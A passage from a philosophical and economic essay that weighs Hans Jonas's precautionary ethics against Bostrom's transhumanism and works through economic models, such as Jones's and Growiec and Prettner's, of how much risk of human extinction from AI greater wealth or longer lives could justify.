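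Jonas still has to explain who would suffer the loss. This is easy if somebody alters people after they are born, because those people lose an ability that they had or would have had. It is harder if genetic engineers create people who never had the ability. Without the engineering, other people would have been born in their place, so the engineered people cannot say that they would otherwise have been better off. For them, Jonas has to rely on the duty to the idea of the human being, a duty that is difficult to prove.

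### The posthuman reply

Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and they think Jonas's caution could itself deprive humanity of a great deal. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. The capacities he discusses are healthspan (the time a person stays healthy and active), cognition and emotion. He grants that some posthuman lives would be wretched, but argues that others would be very good and that becoming posthuman could be very good for most people now alive.

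He asks the reader to imagine improving step by step. At first you concentrate better and remember names when you need them. Much later you celebrate your 170th birthday, stronger than ever, and listen to music as far above Mozart as Mozart is above bad background music. You also comfort friends after misfortunes and work for an organization that tries to reduce the suffering of wild animals.

Bostrom's posthuman feels for others and works to help them, so it has kept the capacity for responsibility and extended it to creatures that few people now try to help. By Jonas's own criterion, it has not lost the human essence. Jonas and Bostrom disagree less about what a good descendant would be like than about whether people can be trusted to produce one. Jonas asked who would design the new human beings and by what standards, and whether anyone has the right to experiment on future people. Bostrom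 expressly sets aside risks, costs and social consequences, so his essay supports the view that a posthuman life would be valuable but leaves open whether anyone should take risks to achieve it.

In an earlier essay, *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2005) is more explicit about what humanity could lose. He compares present humans to chimpanzees, who cannot understand human ambitions or philosophy. We may be just as unable to imagine the best lives open to our descendants. He wants to avoid an existential catastrophe whatever the sacrifice, and he counts a permanent loss of our potential to develop further as one. If the best lives are posthuman, a humanity that survived for a million years but never reached them would have lost most of its potential.

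People could therefore also lose what is at stake by refusing a technology. Suppose that extinction has a value of 0, a long future of ordinary human lives has a value of 1, and a posthuman future has a value of 10. Permanent refusal forfeits nine-tenths of what was at stake if we measure losses from the best possible future, but nothing if we measure them from what people already have. Bostrom's definition requires the first starting point, while Jonas's remarks about surplus suggest the second.

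Jonas cannot dismiss the point entirely, however, because he also wants to keep humanity's possibilities open. If a world government banned a technology forever, destroyed the knowledge needed to build it, and watched everyone closely enough to stop them from trying again, people would survive but could no longer decide for themselves whether to build it. They might lose the power to decide many other questions too. Such a ban would endanger people's capacity to decide, which Jonas wants to protect.

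A temporary refusal is much less dangerous. If one generation bans a technology for fifty years, the next can study it further and lift the ban, whereas nobody can reverse an extinction. Transhumanists who care about humanity's long-run potential therefore have reason to accept a delay that makes success more likely. The delay becomes an existential loss only if it destroys the means of ending it, or if every generation decides to wait. It also harms people who die in the meantime, but that harm is not existential.

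### Radical life extension

Bostrom regards a much longer healthspan as an obvious improvement, but Jonas worried mainly about what the resulting shortage of young people would do to the species. He thought the wonder and curiosity of people seeing the world for the first time might protect humanity from boredom and routine. He also suspected that each of us needs a fixed limit on our lifespan to make our days count.

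Longer lives would make young people scarcer. If a population stays the same size and everyone dies at 80, a quarter of the people are under 20. That share falls to about 12% if everyone dies at 170, the age in Bostrom's story, and to 2.5% if everyone dies at 800. So doubling the length of life would leave many children in the world, and only a far more extreme extension would bring about the society Jonas feared.

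The philosophers Paolo Becchi and Roberto Franzini Tibaldeo (2017), in *Hans Jonas und die Überwindung des Menschen*, draw a broader objection from Jonas's philosophy of biology. In their view, transhumanists treat human vulnerability as a defect to remove, although it is part of life itself. An organism exists only by constantly renewing itself, so it can always fail to do so, and for Jonas life is mortal because it is life. But this shows only that living things can die, not that they must die by the age of ninety, and Bostrom's posthuman could still have a fatal accident.

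Longer life does not destroy the essence of humanity as Jonas describes it, because a person of 170 can be as responsible as a person of 70. His worry becomes serious if the old keep all positions of power and the few young people can never change anything. That would close off possibilities, but people could prevent it without dying, for example by limiting how long anyone may hold office.

### Engineered contentment

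Suppose a company develops a harmless treatment that makes people permanently content, whatever happens to them. Everyone takes it, and their children inherit the effect. Anyone who cares only about suffering and early death will find nothing to regret, and anyone who judges a life by how pleasant it feels will consider the treatment a great success.

Jonas would regard it as a catastrophe because the feeling would be unconnected to its proper objects. A mother who felt the same contentment whether her child was well or gravely ill would have lost her main reason to call a doctor. People treated in this way might still be able to reason, but they would seldom see anything that called for their help.

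Bostrom has reason to agree. He defines the capacity for emotion as including the ability to respond to people and situations "with appropriate affect", and his improved human can still be angry when anger is justified. A treatment that made people permanently content would destroy this ability, so it could count as a disaster under his definition of existential risk. The posthuman view therefore does not justify every pleasant future.

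Bostrom and Jonas disagree about smaller changes. Bostrom observes that our usual level of happiness seems to be largely genetic and that most people never find lasting joy. He would like to raise that level. Jonas distrusts any direct route to happiness that bypasses a person's own life and achievements. But a treatment that made an unhappy person somewhat more cheerful could leave her just as able to grieve or to notice injustice, and might give her more energy to act. If so, it would be harmless by Jonas's own criterion. A change that made people permanently contented would be more dangerous, because they would never want to undo it.

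### Lasting transfer of decisions to AI

People could also keep their bodies and minds as they are but hand over important decisions to AI systems. These systems might make the laws, run the economy and settle disputes, and do it well, but nobody could take the power back.

According to Chernilo, Jonas holds that people are responsible for what they have the power to affect. If they gave up their power over the future, they would also give up their responsibility for it, even if nobody had altered their brains. They could still be good friends and parents, so they would keep some responsibility, but not for what becomes of humanity. On Jonas's view this is a grave loss, and it is easy to overlook because people would look and feel much as they do now.

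Chernilo also reports a view of Jonas's that is in some tension with this verdict. Jonas doubted that democracies would restrain themselves enough for the sake of the future, and he would accept rule by well-meaning experts as a lesser evil. He evidently didn't think that everyone must share in major decisions. He could reply that experts are human beings, so humanity as a whole remains responsible when they rule. A supporter of AI rule might then ask why whoever takes responsibility must be human.

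Jonas's answer rests partly on his account of purposes. As Tiarsmith explains it, a clock has a purpose only in the sense that its maker had one. A court of law is also a human creation, but it has a purpose of its own because its judges share the aim of doing justice. If an AI system is like a clock, nobody would answer for the many decisions made in a world governed by AI. But if an AI system could hold aims of its own and answer for its actions, Jonas's reason for valuing humanity would apply to it as well.

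Some philosophers would go further and count such a system as human. In 2013 Bostrom defined humanity as intelligent life originating on Earth, and Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill include even non-biological descendants if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. Torres warns that two people may therefore agree that human extinction should be prevented, while one of them would let AI replace our species. The people replaced would still die under the broad definition, which affects only whether their deaths would also be the end of humanity.

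Transhumanists have their own reason to be wary of handing government to AI. Bostrom writes that they want people to gain more control over their own lives, and people who lived comfortably but depended on an AI government would have less. Much therefore depends on whether people could take the decisions back. A city that lets an AI system run its traffic lights can switch to another system next year, but a legal right to replace an AI government would be of little use after a few generations if nobody still knew how to govern.

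## What makes a benefit surplus, and what a utopia would be worth

People could agree that a posthuman future would be splendid and still disagree about whether anybody needs it. This disagreement matters because Jonas's conditional rule forbids staking everything for a surplus benefit, so anyone who applies the rule has to be able to recognize such benefits.

### Three definitions

A benefit might count as surplus because

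- people who forgo it are no worse off than they are now (the no-worse-off definition),
- people who forgo it still have what they need (the need definition), or
- people who forgo it could get it later by a safer route (the safer-route definition).

Four hypothetical projects each carry a small chance of ending humanity. One would produce faster computers, another a cure that ends malaria, a third a treatment that stops ageing, and the fourth a defence against an asteroid that will otherwise kill everyone.

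Faster computers are surplus by all three definitions. Without them, people would still have their current machines. Slow programs deprive few people of anything they need, and engineers could improve chips by slower and safer methods.

Malaria kills several hundred thousand people a year, most of them young children in Africa. If people forgo the cure, the world is no worse off than it is now, so the cure is surplus by the no-worse-off definition. But a child who dies of malaria lacks something she needs. Ordinary research might also produce a cure, which would make the risky project unnecessary for everyone except those who die in the meantime.

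An end to ageing would also be surplus by the no-worse-off definition, since people have always aged. It is unclear whether it would be surplus by the need definition, because people disagree about whether anyone needs more than a normal lifespan. Jonas thought nobody does, while those who regard ageing as a fatal condition think people do. Safer research might eventually succeed, but too late for people who are already old.

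Without the asteroid defence everybody dies, so it is not surplus under the no-worse-off or need definitions. Under the safer-route definition, the answer depends on when the asteroid will arrive. If it will arrive in 200 years, and in 50 years engineers will have a harmless way to deflect it, the dangerous defence is surplus because people can wait for the harmless one.

| Benefit | No worse off than now | Still have what they need | Safer route later |
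| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster computers | Surplus | Surplus | Surplus |
| Malaria cure | Surplus | Not surplus | Surplus, except for those who die waiting |
| End to ageing | Surplus | Disputed | Surplus, except for those who die waiting |
| Asteroid defence | Not surplus | Not surplus | Depends on the date of impact |

The no-worse-off definition gives the wrong result for malaria because it counts a harm as acceptable merely because it is already happening. By the same definition, release would be a surplus benefit for a prisoner who is being tortured. One could instead compare each person's future with her present. A healthy child who catches malaria next year will be worse off than she is today, so preventing her illness would not be a surplus benefit. But then almost everything that prevents illness or death, including an end to ageing, would stop being surplus too.

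Some of Jonas's wording fits the no-worse-off definition, as when he describes technology as constant improvement on what people have already achieved. But he thinks people can forgo the improvement because it exceeds what is necessary. Only the need definition can explain why he concedes that very poor people, who have little to lose, may gamble with what they have. They would be no worse off than now if they refused the gamble, so under the no-worse-off definition its benefits would be surplus and could not justify it.

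Assume that for people with little to lose, refusing the gamble is worth 5, winning is worth 100, and losing is worth 0. They break even at a 95% risk of losing, so they have reason to accept any risk up to that level. This reasoning does not extend to a technology that might end humanity, because the poor would then also be risking the lives of people who have much to lose. Poverty also does not always mean having little to lose. A farmer who lives on two dollars a day may value her life and her children as much as anyone does.

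The safer-route definition is about whether the risk is necessary, so it combines well with the need definition. A risky project serves only surplus benefits if, without it, people would still have what they need or could get it by safer means in time. The combined definition doesn't settle what people need. If they need only food, shelter and freedom from severe pain, most new technology is surplus, but very little of it is if they also need a long life and the chance to develop every talent.

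### Whether averting evil matters more than gaining good

When Jonas says that people can live without the highest good but not with the greatest evil, he must mean "live an acceptable life". People have survived slavery and famine, so if he meant only survival, even escape from slavery would count as a surplus benefit, and he would hardly call it that.

The premise therefore concerns where people end up, not whether bad changes are larger than good ones. Suppose we score lives from 0, for losing everything, to 100, for the highest good, and a life is acceptable from 50 upward. People at 60 who gamble everything for the highest good would gain 40 points if they won and lose 60 if they lost. If every point counts equally, they break even at a 40% risk of losing. To justify prohibiting the gamble, Jonas has to give extra weight to the points below 50.

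| How much the points below 50 count | Break-even risk for people at 60 | Break-even risk for people at 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As much as the points above | 40% | 60% |
| Ten times as much | 7% | 27% |
| More than any number of points above | 0% | 20% |

In the middle row, the gap between winning and losing grows to 50 ordinary points plus 50 that count tenfold, or 550. People at 60 would still gain only 40, and 40 / 550 is about 7%. The last row reproduces the conditional rule, under which people whose lives are acceptable may take no risk to gain more, but people below the threshold may take some risk to reach it.

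Jonas would be appalled by a 7% chance of ending humanity, so he needs the absolute priority in the last row, not just a strong preference for averting evil. Absolute priority is much harder to defend because it rules out even a one-in-a-trillion risk for an enormous improvement, although people regularly take greater risks with their own lives to go to a concert.

The philosopher Karl Popper defended a related asymmetry in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He held that people who suffer have a claim on our help, whereas people who are doing well have no comparable claim to be made happier. He concluded that governments should fight particular evils, such as poverty and disease, instead of trying to build an ideal society. Jonas shares this distrust of utopias. But Popper's principle favors a malaria cure, so it supports the need definition and not a general preference for leaving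 things as they are.

Negative utilitarians go further and make reducing suffering the only aim, or the one that always comes first. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that, on this view, a ruler who could kill everyone instantly and painlessly would have a duty to do so, since nobody would suffer afterwards. Concern for suffering alone therefore cannot explain why people should not gamble with human survival. Jonas must also claim that even a painless death takes from people something they cannot do without.

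### Gains described as relief

Almost any gain can be described as relief from an evil. A faster computer frees people from waiting, and even paradise would free them from disappointment. If a benefit counts as surplus only under some descriptions, supporters of any project can choose a description that makes the project permissible.

The way a choice is described affects people's judgments. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, discuss an experiment about a disease that will kill 600 people unless somebody acts. 72% of participants preferred a program that would save 200 people for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving all 600. Other participants had the same choice in different words, and only 22% chose the certain option when it was described as 400 people dying.

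This objection does not defeat the need definition, which depends only on how people would fare without the benefit. However we describe the benefits, a child dying of malaria is badly off and a man waiting for a web page to load is not.

The objection that benefits spread is harder to answer. Faster computers help chemists find drugs, so a malaria patient may need faster computers. With eight billion people alive, nearly every general-purpose technology will help somebody who lacks something essential, so hardly any would count as surplus. Jonas's best answer is to ask whether there is a safer route. If chemists could find the same drug on today's computers with a little more time, the patient needs the drug but not the dangerous project. Supporters of the project therefore have to show both how much good it would do and that no safer means would help her in time.

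### The reversal test

People may also judge that life today is good enough mainly because they are used to it. Bostrom and Ord call this status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. They cite a survey that offered six combinations of price and reliability to two groups of California electricity customers, one with reliable service and one with cheaper, less reliable service. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose the combination they already had, and only 5.7% chose the one the other group had. Among customers with less reliable service, 58.3% chose their own combination and 5.8% chose the reliable one.

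The reversal test is a way to detect this bias. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would make things worse, we ask whether decreasing it would make things better. If she says no, she should explain why the present amount is better than both a little more and a little less. A quantity that could take many values is unlikely to be at its best value by chance, so if she has no explanation, we have reason to suspect bias.

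Bostrom and Ord mainly discuss intelligence, but they also apply the test to lifespan. The US President's Council on Bioethics had worried that much longer lives might be worth less, yet it said it would not want to reverse the past century's gains. Bostrom and Ord think that if the council rejected both shorter and longer maximum lifespans, it would have to explain why the present one is right.

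Jonas's worry about a shortage of young people faces a similar challenge. If everyone died at 60 instead of 80, the share of people under 20 would rise from a quarter to a third, but few of his admirers would welcome the change. They could reply that he was thinking of much longer extensions of life. Bostrom and Ord grant that their reversal test is less decisive about very large changes, because the range they span is more likely to include the best value.

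A person can believe that more wealth would be good and still refuse to risk humanity for it, so applying the test to gambles means asking whether she would take the same risk to avoid an equal loss. Suppose that a crop disease will lower everyone's quality of life from 60 points to 55 unless people use a technology that might end humanity. Someone who would accept the risk to stay at 60, but not to rise from 60 to 65, favors the status quo. Someone who follows the need definition passes the test because she refuses in both cases, since 55 is still acceptable. But she must also be willing to let people lose much of what they have, down to the level of need, before she would endanger humanity.

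Bostrom and Ord accept that risk can be a good reason to leave things as they are if the possible losses outweigh the possible gains. They add that uncertainty also includes unexpected benefits. A tribe of *Australopithecus*, a prehuman relative of ours, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans could not have foreseen literature or music.

Bostrom and Ord devised the Double Reversal Test to account for risk and other costs of change. In their example, a poison in the water supply will cause mild brain damage, and people take a gene therapy that raises their intelligence just enough to cancel the effect. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than before. Poisoning the water again to prevent this would be absurd. They infer that people would have strong reason to want the therapy even if the water had never contained the poison.

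This inference fails for a therapy with a transition risk, a one-off chance of catastrophe when people first use it. They took that risk to avoid brain damage, and they have already survived it by the time the poison disappears. Keeping the extra intelligence adds no further risk, so they can be glad to have it without believing that it alone would have justified the original risk. The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argues more generally that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than its inventors recognize.

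The best reply to the charge of bias is that a loss such as extinction is irreversible, whereas refusing a benefit often only delays it. If the benefit would have lasted a thousand years, a ten-year delay removes 1% of it, but extinction would destroy all of it and everything else.

But for the child with malaria, dying without the cure is as irreversible as extinction is for humanity. Supporters of a risky project can therefore appeal to irreversible losses too, although they must weigh the deaths of some people against the chance that everyone dies.

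### Bloch's paradise of leisure

The argument so far has assumed that a utopia would be good, which Jonas also doubted. In the last chapter of his book, he attacks the German Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch, who in *The Principle of Hope* looks forward to a classless society in which machines do most of the necessary work. People there would fill their leisure with activity, and each person's hobby would become a profession.

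Jonas thought the world could not sustain Bloch's society. According to the Claremont Review of Books, he argued that raising everyone to the living standards of developed countries would exhaust fossil fuels, and that the heat from nuclear energy would upset the climate. He also argued that even if the society were sustainable, it would be bad for people because they would lose spontaneity, freedom and contact with reality.

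A hobby gives pleasure partly because people take it up when they feel like it and nothing depends on it. Jonas knew many scholars who were devoted to their hobbies but would not have given up their professions for them. He thought a hobby would become drudgery if a person had to pursue it all day as a duty.

People would lose freedom because the state would have to pay for the hobbies and would expect something in return. Officials would fear that idle citizens might turn to drugs, crime or revolt, so they would make sure everyone was busy. They would find occupations for people who had none and keep psychological records on them from school age onward.

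Jonas considers the loss of reality the worst of the three. People in this society would know that their activities made no difference, and that doing them carelessly or not at all would cause no harm beyond setting a bad example. He compares a Phoenician merchant who sailed through storms to earn his living with a modern sportsman who sails for recognition. Bloch's view seems to imply that the sportsman's efforts are worthier of a human being because they are unnecessary, which Jonas calls absurd. Jonas thinks people are free only in dealing with necessity, much as a force needs something to push against.

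He did not think love and friendship could fill the gap, because friends need something in the world to care about together, and a married couple shares the worries of a lifetime. He also remembered how enthusiastically young men from comfortable German families had greeted the First World War, and saw in their enthusiasm the danger of a hunger for reality.

The losses of spontaneity and freedom depend on Bloch's particular arrangements. A society could avoid much of both by paying everyone an unconditional income and letting people drop hobbies that bored them. The loss of reality is more serious, since it would occur wherever machines met every need. But Jonas makes necessity look better than it is. The storms that made the merchant's work serious also drowned merchants, and nobody would bring back an extinct disease to give doctors important work. If less hardship would take away people's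 dignity, Jonas has to explain why more hardship would not increase it.

### Deep Utopia

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a future that goes further than Bloch's. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts it with the "shallow" utopias of most earlier writers, where people still face scarcity and illness but share goods fairly and have free health care. In a deep utopia, people face almost no practical problems. *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) describes such a society as "post-instrumental", because AI could do almost anything better than people, including what people do for their own enrichment.

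A potter in Bloch's society makes pots that a factory could make better, but she still has to practice to become skilled. In a deep utopia, a machine might give her the skill directly. Jonas's complaint about lost reality would then apply to her efforts to improve herself as well as to her pots.

The Kirkus review of *Deep Utopia* quotes Bostrom's remark that "We appear in no imminent danger of running out of woe", and notes that he uses a hypothetical utopia to examine what gives life meaning. He is optimistic about living there. He argues that even if such lives had less meaning than ours, they could be so rich in other ways, including immense pleasure, that they might make up for the loss. Jonas, who distrusts direct routes to happiness, would not accept less meaning in exchange for these other benefits.

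No existing society can settle the dispute. Retired people are the closest example. Many of them live well without having to work, but the people around them still have real needs. A grandfather who nurses his sick granddaughter does something that matters. In a deep utopia, an AI system would nurse her better if she ever fell ill, though she might still want her grandfather. Some purposes could therefore survive because people want care from particular people, not just good results. It is hard to know whether there would be enough of these purposes to fill a life.

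The value of a utopia matters even to someone who rejects Jonas's rule and simply weighs the risk against the benefit. For people at 60 points, a utopia worth 100 gives a break-even risk of 40%. If the loss of purpose reduces its value to 75, the break-even risk falls to 15 / 75, or 20%. If the utopia is worth no more than 60, it justifies no risk.

The doubts apply to some benefits more than others. Ending malaria would meet an urgent need and still leave people with plenty to do. People could enjoy that benefit in a shallow utopia, or in a world much like the present one with better medicine. The further benefits of a deep utopia are mostly surplus by the need definition, and their value is most in doubt. The strongest case for taking a risk therefore rests on benefits that fall far short of utopia, which are also the ones people could most likely get by safer means.

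## How much risk extra wealth could justify

Jonas distinguished sharply between what people need and what they could do without. Economists usually assume a gradual decline instead, with each extra dollar worth a little less than the one before. This lets them calculate how much risk to human survival a given increase in wealth would justify. Their answers range from far below 1% to more than 90%, largely because of different assumptions about how quickly extra money loses its value and how much a year of life is worth.

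### How quickly extra money loses its value

An extra $1,000 a year might let a poor family eat better, but a millionaire would hardly notice it. Each further unit of a good, such as income, adds less to wellbeing than the one before, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. They commonly assume that the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/c^γ, where c is a person's yearly consumption and γ (gamma) measures how quickly the value falls as consumption rises. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If γ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much, and if γ is 3, an eighth.

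Adding up the value of all the dollars gives the utility of a year of life:

u(c) = ū + log c, if γ = 1

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), for any other γ

Being dead has a utility of zero, and the constant ū sets how much better it is to be alive. The variable c measures consumption in multiples of today's average, so c = 1 today.

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to utility, about 0.69, so utility grows without limit. When γ is 2, the first doubling adds 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8, and the total gain never reaches 1 however many doublings follow. Whenever γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, ū, and even infinite wealth would only raise it to that limit.

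### A single gamble for unlimited wealth

Suppose switching on a machine will either kill everyone at once or make everyone permanently rich, while leaving it off will keep consumption at today's level. The break-even risk depends on how much the riches are worth compared with staying alive. Let a year of life be worth v times a year's consumption.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) estimates v from the figure of about $10 million that Americans commonly use for the value of a life. If a worker wants an extra $1,000 to accept one additional chance in 10,000 of dying, the implied value of a life is $10 million. Jones spreads this over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live, which gives $250,000 a year. Dividing that by average consumption of about $40,000 a year gives a v of roughly 6.

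On the scale of the utility function, refusing the gamble is then worth v and losing it is worth 0. Unlimited wealth is worth v + 1/(γ − 1), which is the ceiling. Putting these values into the break-even formula, (W − R) / (W − L), gives

p = 1 / (1 + v(γ − 1)).

With v = 6, the break-even risk is 1/7, or about 14%, if γ is 2, and 1/13, or about 8%, if γ is 3. With logarithmic utility, the gain from extra consumption has no upper limit, so the break-even risk depends on how much consumption rises. If it rose 55-fold, the gain would be log 55, or about 4, and the break-even risk would be 4 / (6 + 4), or 40%.

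| Rise in consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twofold | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| Tenfold | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| 55-fold | 40% | 14% | 8% |
| Unlimited | Any risk short of certainty | 14% | 8% |

In the last two columns, doubling consumption justifies more than half as much risk as unlimited wealth. Nearly all gains beyond a tenfold rise are surplus, in the sense that they justify almost no further risk. Jonas would welcome that result, but he would object to how much risk the numbers allow.

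The formula also implies that poorer people should take greater risks, because extra money raises their utility more. If γ is 2, someone with half the average American's consumption breaks even at a 29% risk. Someone with a seventh of it, or about $5,700 a year, has a utility of zero and should accept any gamble. Billions of people live on less than that and consider their lives worth living, so a function that fits average Americans cannot describe everyone whose life is at stake.

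### Running AI for a limited time

Jones studies the choice of how long to run AI, rather than a single gamble of this kind. In his first model, people make that choice in advance, and each year that AI runs raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. To keep the model simple, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and the survivors keep their higher consumption forever. Jones says he made up the yearly risk for illustration.

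Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption but carries a 1% chance of losing everything. Each year of life is worth v years of consumption, so that chance is as bad as losing v% of consumption, and people should run the AI until v reaches 10. The value of v starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because each extra dollar does less for them while their lives are worth as much to them as before.

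With logarithmic utility, v reaches 10 only when consumption has risen 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The chance that the AI kills everyone in that time is 33%. If γ is 2, v reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a total risk of 4%. If γ is 3, people should stop after 2.4 years, at a risk of 2%.

The one-in-three risk is lower than the 40% in the table, although consumption rises 55-fold in both cases. The 40% is the break-even risk, at which taking the gamble is no better than declining it. Jones instead looks for the best time to stop the AI, which comes before the gamble breaks even. Stopping then gives an expected utility of 0.67 × 10 = 6.7, compared with 6 without the AI. The gamble would break even only after about 95 years, with a 61% chance of extinction.

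Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the result. If the yearly risk is 2%, running AI for a year is as bad as losing 12% of consumption and adds only 10%, so people should never switch it on, even with logarithmic utility. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by dropping the assumption that consumption stands still without AI. Allowing for ordinary growth of 2% a year cuts the best length of time to run AI from 37 years to 15 in one case, and to zero in another. The effect is small when AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year.

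Houlden also considers a six-month pause that makes AI slightly safer, assumed to lower the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. Such a pause could increase the value of the future by up to about 3%, but in most cases it reduced that value because people had to wait for the benefits. These findings depend on how much safer the pause makes AI, and they would not apply to a pause that halved the risk.

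### Infinite growth

Jones's second model is closer to the single gamble. People adopt AI permanently or not at all, and they face the whole risk of extinction on the day they adopt it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once. Jones also considers the case where AI halves the death rate. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

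| What AI brings | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

If γ is 2 or 3, infinite consumption justifies only slightly more risk than 10% growth, because people who grow richer by 10% a year soon get close to the ceiling. The limit of 7.1% is half the 14% for the single gamble, in which people who refused stayed at today's consumption forever. In Jones's model, people who refuse AI still get richer, only more slowly, so they have less to gain from the gamble.

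Dario Amodei puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 25%, a range entirely above 7.1%. If he is right and γ is at least 2, Jones's model implies that no amount of wealth would justify the risk.

Jones's later paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), gives a reason to expect the wealth to come slowly. It compares the economy to a chain whose weak links are tasks that hold back the rest of the economy until somebody automates them. Growth speeds up only when machines can do nearly all of these tasks. The dangers may come sooner, since a criminal needs to break only one link, for instance by using AI to hack the financial system.

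Delaying the benefit greatly lowers the highest acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and Jones's other assumptions unchanged, it falls from 7.1% to 2.3% if people face the risk now but infinite consumption arrives only after 30 years of ordinary growth.

### Trading lives against lives

In the last two rows of the table, even people who care little for extra wealth should accept a risk of more than one in four. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units". Extra money adds less utility as people get richer, but an extra year of life is worth about as much as a year that people stand to lose.

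The figure of one in four follows from the death rates alone. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year before allowing for deaths. A 1% death rate raises the total discount to 2% a year, so all future years together are worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of life today. If AI halves the death rate, they are worth 1/0.015, or about 67. People who stake 50 years to get 67 break even at a risk of 17/67, or 25%. The extra wealth from 10% growth raises this limit only to 29% if γ is 2 and 26.5% if γ is 3.

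If AI lowers the death rate, a planner who discounts the future less will accept even more risk. In one of Jones's examples, the weight of future years falls by 0.55% a year without AI and by 0.05% with it. The years ahead are worth 182 without AI and 2,000 with it, so the limit on acceptable risk rises to 91%. If AI doesn't reduce the death rate, the same change in discounting lowers the limit for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%, because people have a more valuable future to lose.

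The acceptable risk depends on whose lives the calculation counts. On a person-affecting view, people now alive would gain the extra years, and Jones's limits of 25 to 30% apply to them if they discount their own futures by 1% a year. Bostrom's calculation with 40 and 60 years of life rests on the same comparison. On an impersonal view, the gain may come from an increase in population. In Jones's example, AI doubles how long people live while the number born each year stays the same. The population therefore doubles, and a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing would accept a risk of up to 50%. But if people had fewer children and the population stayed the same size, longer lives would justify no risk for that planner, because no more people would be enjoying life in any given year than before.

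Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. He recognizes that many people disagree, and that adopting their view could lower his limits on risk. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, offer one reason for the disagreement. A purely selfish person has no reason to care whether she dies alone or with everyone else, but someone who cares about her descendants does, because extinction would leave none to outlive her. In their model, if births in a family line exactly replace deaths, the deaths of individuals cause the line no loss, and extinction is the only danger. Someone who thinks this way would not accept a higher risk of extinction in exchange for a lower death rate.

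### A much lower limit

The same two economists put the acceptable risk far lower in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine a benevolent planner who chooses between growth of 1.75% a year without an AI takeover and, in their main example, 30% a year with one. The planner accepts a risk of immediate extinction of at most 45% if γ is 1, 0.28% if γ is 1.5 (which they consider realistic), and about one in 87,000 if γ is 2.

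Jones's limit for rapid growth at γ = 2 is 4.9%, more than 4,000 times Growiec and Prettner's. The two models discount the future differently and assume different growth rates, but the gap comes mainly from the value they give to life, v. Jones sets v at 6 regardless of γ. Growiec and Prettner set the utility of bare subsistence equal to that of death, and measure today's consumption as a multiple of subsistence. Their results imply a multiple of about 47,000. In their model, v rises from about 11 at γ = 1 to about 430 at γ = 1.5 and about 47,000 at γ = 2.

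If a year's consumption is $40,000, a v of 430 means a year of life is worth about $17 million. Few people act as if that were true. Setting v at 6 and keeping the rest of the example the same raises the limit at γ = 1.5 from 0.28% to about 16%. The low limits therefore depend on a value of life far above the one governments use, and do not show that a moderate dislike of risk rules out the gamble.

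Some other results concern dangers that come later. If AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, the planner with γ = 1.5 would still use it as long as humanity survived for at least 196 years, because a 3% discount rate gives almost no weight to anything after that. Someone who thinks later generations matter as much as the present one will reject both the discount rate and this conclusion. But if the yearly risk kept rising as people grew richer, the same planner would essentially never choose AI.

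### How much to pay for safety

If we assume that somebody will build advanced AI, the question becomes how much people should pay to make it safer, rather than whether to take the gamble. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts by calculating that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, more than the average American produces in a year. He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

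The best amount to spend also depends on how much risk the spending removes. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the next ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending an entire year's national output would remove half of the removable part. The best amount would then be 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This counts only the interests of people now alive. If they also cared about one future generation as large as their own, the best amount would be 29.5%.

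Nobody knows how effective such spending would be, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. In slides from February 2026, Jones suggests a smaller sum, calling $100 billion, or about a third of 1% of US output, easy to justify.

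Growiec and Prettner arrive at much larger amounts. With γ at 1 and AI-driven growth of 30%, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The remaining eighth would grow by 30% a year, so consumption would return to its starting level in seven or eight years. This result applies to people in a booming AI economy and does not mean that people today should live on an eighth of their income.

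*The Paradox of Doom* adds that people who expect extinction may become less willing to pay for safety. If humanity has a 1% chance of dying out every year, it has only about a 60% chance of lasting another 50 years, so a safety measure that pays off in 50 years loses about 40% of its value. This argument applies to measures with distant benefits, so it gives no reason to neglect a danger expected in the next few years.

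### Evidence on the value of extra money

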